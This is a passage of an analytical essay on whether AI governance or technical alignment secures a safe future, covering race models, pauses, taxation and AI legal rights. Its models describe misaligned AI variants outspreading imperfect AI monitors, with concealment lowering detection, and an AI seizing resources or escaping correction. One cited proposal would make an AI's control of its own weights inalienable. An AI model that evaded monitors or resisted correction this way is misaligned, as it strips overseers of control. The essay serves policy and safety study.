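1. exclusive, so that people who would cause havoc cannot join it;
2. benevolent, so that it tries to secure a good future for everyone;
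3. stable, so that nobody overthrows or corrupts it;
4. successful at alignment, so that its own AI does not cause a disaster.

He adds that it should be resilient enough to survive disasters when they do happen.

If the regime does not keep newcomers out, one reckless newcomer can undo everyone else's precautions. Casper expects exclusion to be difficult because rival groups tend to make the same breakthroughs at about the same time. Within a few months in 2022, for example, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others released systems that made images or videos from text. Competition law may also stop companies from shutting out rivals. If several groups share control, each would rather have the others pay for keeping newcomers out.

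If the regime is exclusive but not benevolent, everyone outside it is at its mercy. Casper doubts that great power makes people generous, because most billionaires have far more than they could use and few of them devote themselves to others. Stability is also rare. The longest continuous government he could find was the Republic of Venice, which lasted 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time. If alignment fails, the regime's other qualities achieve little, because it does not control its own machines.

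Christiano objected in the comments that this is a problem of governance in general. He argued that any technology that made destruction easier would create it, and that solving alignment would give the world an unknown amount of time before the next such danger. Casper replied that many of the useful measures are specific to AI. But if Christiano is right, a lasting order would also have to cope with dangers that AI helps people invent, such as new weapons.

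### What would keep such an order going

"Benevolent" and "stable" describe a good regime without explaining why it would stay good. Four more conditions help to fill that gap.

People would need a claim on resources that does not depend on wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Firms eventually automate every task that growth depends on. People may keep some other tasks, but their wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If a day of bookkeeping takes $4 of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper much more than $4 a day. Wages could still be high if computing were expensive, but labour's share of total income approaches zero either way. People with no other claim on resources would depend on the generosity of other people or of machines to survive.

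Leaders would have to answer to people who could remove them, and power would have to be transferred in an orderly way. Otherwise the country would be like one with a good ruler and no successor. Both requirements apply to the people who instruct AI systems as much as to presidents.

The aims of AI systems would have to survive copying and updating. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share *x* of their resources to people. Misaligned variants leave nothing, so without monitoring they grow faster. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take a fraction *σ* of its resources. The misaligned variants spread whenever *σq* is less than *x*. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20 per cent, and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and take 80 per cent of their resources. The expected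 penalty is then 40 per cent, and the misaligned variants die out.

The result is less secure if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them will be misaligned too. Detection then gets worse as misaligned variants spread, and there is a tipping point at a misaligned share of

1 − *x*/(*σq*₀),

where *q*₀ is the detection rate when all the monitors are sound. With the numbers above, the population recovers if fewer than half its members are misaligned, and otherwise the misaligned ones take over. If better concealment cut *q*₀ from 50 to 30 per cent, the tipping point would fall to about 17 per cent. A complete technical solution would stop aims from drifting by accident, but an owner could still deliberately build less generous systems because they grow faster.

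Finally, people would need a way to correct mistakes, including those of the founders. Suppose the founders guaranteed everyone $50,000 a year for ever but forgot to adjust it for inflation. At 3 per cent inflation, the payment would be worth about $11,400 in today's money after 50 years. If nobody could amend the guarantee, everyone would gradually become poor. But people could also abuse rules that are easy to change, so changing them should be fairly easy for a large majority and very hard for a small group.

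### One dominant system, or several in balance

David Duvenaud says there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). In his own summary of the workshop, he describes the best plan so far as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold. Still, people have sketched several kinds of order that might meet the conditions.

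The simplest stable order would be one with a single aligned AI system that nobody can challenge. According to Casper, Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a flourishing future might resemble extinction in that a civilisation that reached it would tend to stay there. If so, humanity would have to get AI right only once. A dominant system could exclude dangerous rivals and protect its own aims from tampering.

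It would also need nothing from people, so they would do well only if it cared about them. Mohseni measures this care by a number *α* between 0 and 1, which is the weight an AI gives to human well-being, with the rest going to a goal of its own. Suppose people need a share *x* of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and let *b* be their well-being at that level and *κ* the AI's output per unit of resources. An AI that can manage without people will leave them enough only if

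*α* ≥ *κx*/(*κx* + *b*).

In Mohseni's units, *b* is about 0.63. If people need a tenth of all resources, *α* must be at least 0.61 when *κ* is 10, and at least 0.994 when *κ* is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the minimum *α* rises with *κ* because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for every acre it leaves to people. The minimum stops rising if technology reduces what people need as fast as it raises *κ*, or if the AI's own goal is easy to satisfy. Mohseni doubts that people's needs will fall that fast, because they will always need some land, food and energy.

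With a complete technical solution, the builders could set *α* as high as they liked, or make the AI care only about the builders. If a single system is dominant, the whole risk therefore depends on that one choice, unless the system is corrigible and the people who control it are accountable.

A balance among several systems or states spreads the risk, and each can resist the others' abuses. But generosity may be a disadvantage in competition. At Duvenaud's workshop, Carlsmith asked whether good societies could compete with "locusts", meaning people or machines that use all their resources to multiply as fast as possible. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens'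 welfare. This gives some hope for a world led by the United States and China, but the equilibrium would have to hold if a third power emerged.

AI might help rivals trust one another. Critch and Krueger point out that programs with different goals can cooperate if each can read the other's code and so predict what it will do. For instance, a program might keep to a treaty only after checking that the other side's program will do the same. But two programs that can make a deal with each other may have no reason to include anyone else. For a balance to mainly benefit people, each side would have to serve its own population, and so would need to meet the conditions at home.

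### A lasting ban with limited tools

Another possibility is to use AI only as a tool and not build AGI. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope presented a near-future scenario at the workshop in which countries coordinate to limit AGI that can act on its own. People would keep most of their bargaining power, because firms and armies would still need them. Elections, courts and strikes would work much as they do now, so society could still use them to correct its mistakes.

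This order needs fewer new institutions at home than the others, but it depends on an enforcement system that must outlast every government that sets it up. Governments would also have to pay constant attention to the boundary between a tool and an AGI. If a ban allowed programs that each did one office job well, and there were a program for every office job, people could lose their wages without anybody having built an AGI. A ban meant to protect people's livelihoods would therefore have to limit how much work AI could replace, as well as how capable any one system was.

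### Owning or taxing the machines

If AGI arrives, people could live on what they own, because companies run by AI would earn profits that go to human shareholders. Duvenaud said in an interview that protections of this kind were a great idea, but he gave the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a cautionary example. They owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others.

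Owning a share of everything would avoid that mistake, but people's share would still shrink as they spent. Suppose people start with a small share of all wealth and their investments grow as fast as those of AI systems, but they spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year while the AI systems reinvest everything. People's share would fall to roughly 36 per cent of its original size in 20 years, and to less than 1 per cent in a century. This happens only if AI systems can own wealth or if a few people never spend theirs, so a law on who may own what could prevent it. Most people also own very little, so somebody would have to give them a share.

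Taxes could do that. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers, so governments collect less from taxes on wages and have to rely more on taxing what people buy. In the second, AGI systems produce most of what has value and use a growing share of resources. A tax on human spending then misses most of the economy. In the example above, it could reach at most 0.6 per cent of all income.

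Governments would have to tax the AGI systems themselves, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting a renewable resource such as fish. Suppose AGI systems own 100 units of wealth that grow by 30 per cent a year, and the government taxes that wealth at the end of each year. A 10 per cent tax raises 13 units in the first year and a 20 per cent tax raises 26. But the lower tax leaves more wealth to grow, so from the seventh year on it raises more each year. In the twentieth year it raises about 257 units, compared with about 55 under the higher tax. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value future revenue relative to present revenue.

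Korinek and Lockwood also consider public wealth funds and windfall clauses, which are promises by companies to share extraordinary profits. A public fund that owned a large part of the AI economy and paid everyone a dividend would give people a claim to income that did not depend on wages. But that claim would be only as secure as the government behind it, so people would also need those in control to be accountable, and they would have to obtain both the claim and the accountability while they still had some leverage. The dividend would also have to reach people in other countries, since a fund for Americans would do nothing for someone in Ghana.

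### Trading with AIs that have legal rights

The orders above assume either that AI systems share people's aims or that nobody builds the dangerous ones. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how people could live in peace with AGIs whose goals conflict with ours. They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as companies already can.

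In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, they get 1,000 each. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts let the two sides trade. Each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 exchanges a peaceful side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized. Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because neither side wants to be peaceful alone. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

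They leave out that people and machines may value later gains less than earlier ones, and expect that including this would generally just require more exchanges. But it could matter more than that, because if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), however long it continues. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 99.94 per cent. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of less than about 20 per cent a year, which seems realistic. But *d* must also allow for the chance that trade will end. If there were a 1 per cent chance each day that the AI would become strong enough to do without people, all future trade would be worth only 300.

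Much therefore depends on how long people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could make this a very long time. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do that job better, to free its computing power for mathematics. This works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to take the power stations and let people starve, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

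Mohseni replies that people must be worth more to the AI than the resources it gives them. If an AI could produce 95 per cent as much without people, their help would be worth 5 per cent of its output, and it would give them at most 5 per cent of the resources. If they needed 10 per cent to live as well as before, no bargain would give them enough. Workers competing with one another would also accept less for their help. Only a group that controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, could hold out for more, and it might not share the gains.

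Salib and Goldstein suggest several safeguards to keep humans and AIs in balance. They would deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, and would require them to keep records for inspectors. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs much more than humans. These measures could make peace last longer, but Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not restrain one powerful enough to win with little loss to itself. Mohseni adds that if AIs came to enforce the law, people's safety would depend on whether those AIs cared about them.

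The proposals also disagree about whether people could still correct mistakes. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already lets authorities override a person's rights after a fair procedure, so they could switch off an AI that had rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make an AI's ownership of its weights and computing power as inalienable as a person's right to their own body, which would make correction much harder. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose that people give up control gradually, as parents do, and eventually negotiate with AI as an independent party. They rely partly on a Berge equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for the other. That would be a very good order to live in, but an AI would have no reason to keep to it unless it already cared about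 people.

### What a halt or a technical solution would supply

The table shows which of the conditions competent governance would meet if nobody had solved alignment, and which a technical alignment solution would meet if governments were weak and divided.

| Condition | A halt alone | A technical solution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Yes, while enforcement works, because nobody has AGI | No, unless the first builders can stop all the others |
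| Benevolent | Not guaranteed, since those who enforce the halt could abuse their power | Only if the builders choose to benefit everyone |
| Stable | Only if the yearly risk of collapse keeps falling | Perhaps under one dominant system, but doubtful among rivals |
| Successful at alignment | Not needed for AGI until the halt ends | Yes |
| A claim on resources without wages | Mostly not needed, unless narrower AI replaces most workers | No, although aligned AI would produce plenty to share |
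| Accountable control and orderly succession | Only as good as existing institutions | No |
| AI aims that survive copying and updating | Not needed for AGI until the halt ends | Yes, unless owners deliberately change them |
| A way to correct mistakes | Yes, if the enforcers remain accountable | Only if the builders make the AI corrigible and its controllers will listen |

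## How far success on one side can make up for failure on the other

Humanity is unlikely to get either a complete technical solution or a halt that never breaks down. The third participant in the 2023 exchange expected people to "muddle through" with a badly organised attempt at international governance, some useful AI tools, and general systems aligned just well enough. That might hold off disaster for a while, and people could use the time to improve both governance and alignment.

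*The scramble* (2026) similarly predicts that governments will not spend years building an agency that understands advanced AI, and that a president will have to make critical decisions quickly with whatever people and plans already exist.

Governance and technical efforts that would each fail alone can succeed together, because governance affects how much time researchers have and technical progress affects how much they need. Suppose researchers need eight more years to solve alignment, and a race would produce dangerous systems in four. A slowdown that adds two years would not be enough on its own, and neither would a technical advance that cuts the remaining work to six years. With both, researchers would have the six years they need.

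### Three pillars

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum describes three "pillars" of a safe transition, each of which can partly replace the others:

- technical alignment, including the ability to tell whether a solution works;
- cautious deployment, which means that organisations able to release an AGI understand the danger and hold back until it is safe;
- coordination, which means that competition does not push any of them to release one too early.

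One writer imagines that humanity needs 100 points for a safe transition, which can come from technical alignment, cautious deployment and coordination. It could get about 33 from each, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others, but it generally needs at least a little of all three. Cautious deployment and coordination are both parts of governance competence, although a careful company can supply some caution without any government. Even a cheap and simple alignment method achieves nothing if the leading developers don't adopt it.

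Several hypothetical cases show how weakness in one area could undermine success in the others. In one, careful companies form a coalition with a large lead, but the US government breaks it up under competition law, and a former member releases an AGI early because it fears the others. In another, the United States has shut down every rival project, but nobody can solve alignment. After ten years of public pressure, the head of the remaining laboratory mistakenly decides that its AGI is probably safe.

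The writer also imagines cases where either technical alignment or governance is nearly enough by itself. Researchers might solve alignment completely and send the solution to every laboratory, so that even a badly led company could use it. Or the United States and China might both be so afraid of AGI that neither releases one for 50 years, until somebody solves alignment.

Nobody can measure these points, and the pillars overlap. A reliable way to read an AI's intentions might be worth 60 points for technical alignment and make another 60 easy to get for deployment, because everyone could see which systems were dangerous. A commenter suggested that the target might also become easier or harder to reach. If people can control the first few generations of AGI, those systems could help defend against later ones, giving humanity more time to collect its 100 points. Early systems could also do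 damage that made the points harder to get.

### Which side deserves more effort

What people should work on depends heavily on whether humanity needs both alignment and governance to succeed or only one of them. Suppose alignment has a 70 per cent chance of success and governance 20 per cent, and neither affects the other. If either is enough, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. If both are needed, it is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent. The table shows how these results change when one of the two chances of success rises by ten percentage points.

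| | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 76% | 14% |
| Alignment rises from 70% to 80% | 84% | 16% |
| Governance rises from 20% to 30% | 79% | 21% |

If either competent governance or an alignment solution is enough, solving alignment makes a difference only in the 80 per cent of cases where governance fails. It is then better to improve alignment, which is already the more likely of the two to succeed. If both are needed, solving alignment helps only in the 20 per cent of cases where governance succeeds, so it is better to improve governance.

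For someone who considers the two views equally likely, raising the chance of success on either side by ten percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by five, whatever the starting chances. Their choice then depends only on which side is easier to improve. Krueger's opponent in the older forum thread thought technical work was much easier, and someone who agrees could reasonably choose it even while doubting that alignment is enough.

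But success at alignment and success at governance are probably related, because a world with sensible leaders who understand the danger is more likely to do well at both. In the extreme case, governance succeeds only in worlds where alignment succeeds too. If the overall chances stay at 70 per cent for alignment and 20 per cent for governance, the chance of at least one success then falls from 76 to 70 per cent, while the chance of both rises from 14 to 20 per cent. Whether humanity needs both therefore matters somewhat less than the first calculation suggested, though it still matters a lot.

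### How each side helps the other

Governance can also make a technical solution more likely. Suppose good governance raises the chance of solving alignment from 65 to 90 per cent, mostly by giving researchers more time. If the chance of good governance is 20 per cent, the overall chance of solving alignment is 70 per cent. If a good outcome needs both, raising the chance of good governance by ten points adds nine points to the chance of a good outcome. It would add only seven if the chance of solving alignment were 70 per cent regardless of governance.

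The amount of time depends on how much political support there is. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies by the support they need.

| Plan | Support | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
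| D | Very little, even inside the company | A small team with limited computing power works alongside the race |

The less time there is, the better the technical work has to go. Plan C might succeed if alignment needs six months of concentrated effort, but is unlikely to if it needs six years.

Even a few years' delay could be well worthwhile. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, which a safe superintelligence would remove. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the aim is to prevent the deaths of people now alive, the delay has to lower the risk by more, because about 0.75 per cent of them die each year. Carlsmith thinks research could easily reduce the risk by more than either figure each year for several years,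 though perhaps not for decades.

He is less sure that governments could hold developers back for decades. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At the newer estimate of sixfold efficiency gains a year, catching up would take about 15 months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but partial coordination is still more likely to delay developers by years than by decades.

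Some technical work is useful only if people are willing to stop when a system looks dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a lot of safety research consists of measuring how dangerous systems are. If a company would release its model whatever the tests showed, better tests would do little to protect anyone.

Technical progress can also help governance. When safety methods are cheaper, companies gain less by breaking a promise to use them, and better monitoring lets governments rely less on trust. AI systems might also help check whether parties are keeping an agreement, although people would first need good reason to trust those systems.

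### How a race cuts safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead teams to neglect safety even when all of them want to avoid a disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

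A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also takes an extra risk *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

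*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
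| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and in most cases so does adding teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can take few precautions without being overtaken. AI companies in 2026 can compare their models on public tests, so they are probably closer to the more dangerous columns.

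The formula for ignorant teams also shows how partial successes combine. A technical advance that halved how much precautions slow teams down would have the same effect as doubling *μ*. With five teams and full enmity, it would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent. Halving enmity instead would do the same, and doing both would cut the chance to 20 per cent. Removing either the slowdown or the enmity entirely would be enough, because teams choose full safety when precautions don't slow them down or when they don't mind who wins. Both sides of the 2023 exchange could therefore be right about this race.

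The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a team with no rivals could cause a disaster.

Real people may also respond to a race differently from the perfectly calculating teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

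Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They chose it more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses that revealed these patterns, and the players endangered only themselves. Still, the results suggest that warning developers about the danger may achieve less than easing the pressure to catch up.

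A company might take too little care even without a close rival. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argues that safety is expensive and also a common good, since the company pays for it but everyone benefits when a catastrophe is avoided. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. An owner who valued their own life at $10 million would count that risk as a $10 cost, although the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths.

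People could therefore fail at alignment even if it is fairly easy. A forum essay compares the task to building the first steam vehicle. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built one in 1769 and reportedly crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes, which steam pumps had never needed. He survived, but the makers of a superintelligence might not get a second try. They might not discover in time that their alignment method needs a small change to work on a more capable model. Or they might know what to do and skip it for fear that a competitor would finish first.

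### How much of a safety gain survives

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the benefit of better safety research to companies that keep racing. In his model, three companies advance from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from an illustrative scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation.

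| What the companies do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race, with 5% of their computing on safety | 75% |
| One slows to the pace that would be best for all three | 57% |
| All three race, with 25% of their computing on safety | 54% |
| All follow a common speed limit that delays them by up to a year | 47% |
| All follow the best common speed limit, with 5% on safety | 6% |
| All follow the best common speed limit, with 25% on safety | 4% |

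Spending five times as much on safety helps, but the companies respond to the lower danger by speeding up, raising the share of computing they devote to making AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. If safety research became more productive instead, the companies would race faster, which would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

The best common speed limit helps much more, but it lengthens the 18 months to 69. It also works only because companies learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. If they learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and they would do best to go at full speed even under a common rule. In this model, good coordination can make up for modest safety research, but not for a complete lack of it.

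The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan chose some of the inputs to make the race match the scenario. But a common speed limit still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent if the initial risk is 25 per cent. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit, so Gan expects its audits to make companies somewhat safer without slowing the race.

He also finds that companies would slow to the best common pace if each published all its discoveries immediately. This is consistent with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. A company that only knows how advanced its rivals are can still try to overtake them, but no company can get ahead if they all share every discovery. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

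### Safety work that makes things worse

Partial progress on alignment can encourage people to use AI before it is safe. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a better one is useful enough to deploy widely while still being untrustworthy. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100 uses, so people use it only 100 times, with one expected failure. If an improved system fails once in 10,000 uses but people use it 10 million times, the expected number of failures rises to 1,000.

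More progress would eventually bring the number down again, so the temporary rise is a poor argument for abandoning safety research. It is a better argument for requiring companies to have evidence, before they deploy a system, that it is safe enough for the planned amount of use.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may postpone the first serious AI failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more harm. They compare such measures to chalk for a climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further.

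Cappelen and colleagues consider the replies that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, that people might limit the damage, and that people might learn from failures. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all harm takes much more precision than causing it. Even if protection and danger stayed evenly matched on average, protection would sometimes fall behind, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

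The argument makes two strong assumptions, that a serious failure will certainly happen and that an early failure will spare people a later and worse one. If people carry on as before after the early failure, allowing it to happen has only added to the harm. An early AI accident would help if it frightened governments into acting, but they might instead blame one careless company and change nothing. Researchers can provide warnings with less harm by demonstrating dangerous behaviour in controlled tests.

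Safety research often makes AI more capable, and the AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could distinguish it from other AI research. The group suggests that companies spend perhaps 25 per cent of their computing on safety and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that secretly used this computing to make its models more capable would then be using its own resources to help its competitors. But full publication might discourage companies from testing their most advanced methods, so the proposal starts at about 5 per cent and allows some exceptions.

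### Pauses that waste time or store up trouble

Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development late rather than early, and it warns that a fixed limit on computing would cause most of its delay while systems were still fairly weak. The project would prefer that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap that risk. In its example, this reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

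Governments could direct resources to safety so that a pause doesn't waste researchers' time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research, defences against misuse, or new applications of existing AI.

Chips may also pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, which people call a hardware overhang. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even when companies stop improving their AI, so after a two-year pause they would have 16 times as much. By his equations, the advance that would have taken 18 months would then take about six and a half months, so the pause would delay the most capable systems by only about a year.

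That year would still be valuable because, in the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, or allow development to resume gradually. Krueger adds that a much larger jump will come when companies stop waiting for people to make decisions. A team may take weeks to discuss a result, while an AI could act on it in milliseconds. Avoiding a pause would not prevent that jump, and a company that kept people in charge would fall behind unless others did the same.

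A pause can also make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. To approve a new system, inspectors would have to see how it works, and Carlsmith worries that inspectors from a rival country would pass on what they learned. Secret projects could then use the leader's methods, which would shorten how long a pause could safely last. An open race would bring secrecy too, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would make joint safety research between the United States and China much harder.

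For these reasons, Carlsmith favours limits that continue at each stage of development over a single pause followed by another race. Developers would have to show that each new system was safe enough, and governments would adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks people should be ready to restrain AI when safety requires it, but he rejects calls for safety researchers to largely give up technical work to campaign for restraint. The best use of the extra time may be to build AI systems that can safely help with alignment research, and people would have to know how to build those systems before relying on them.
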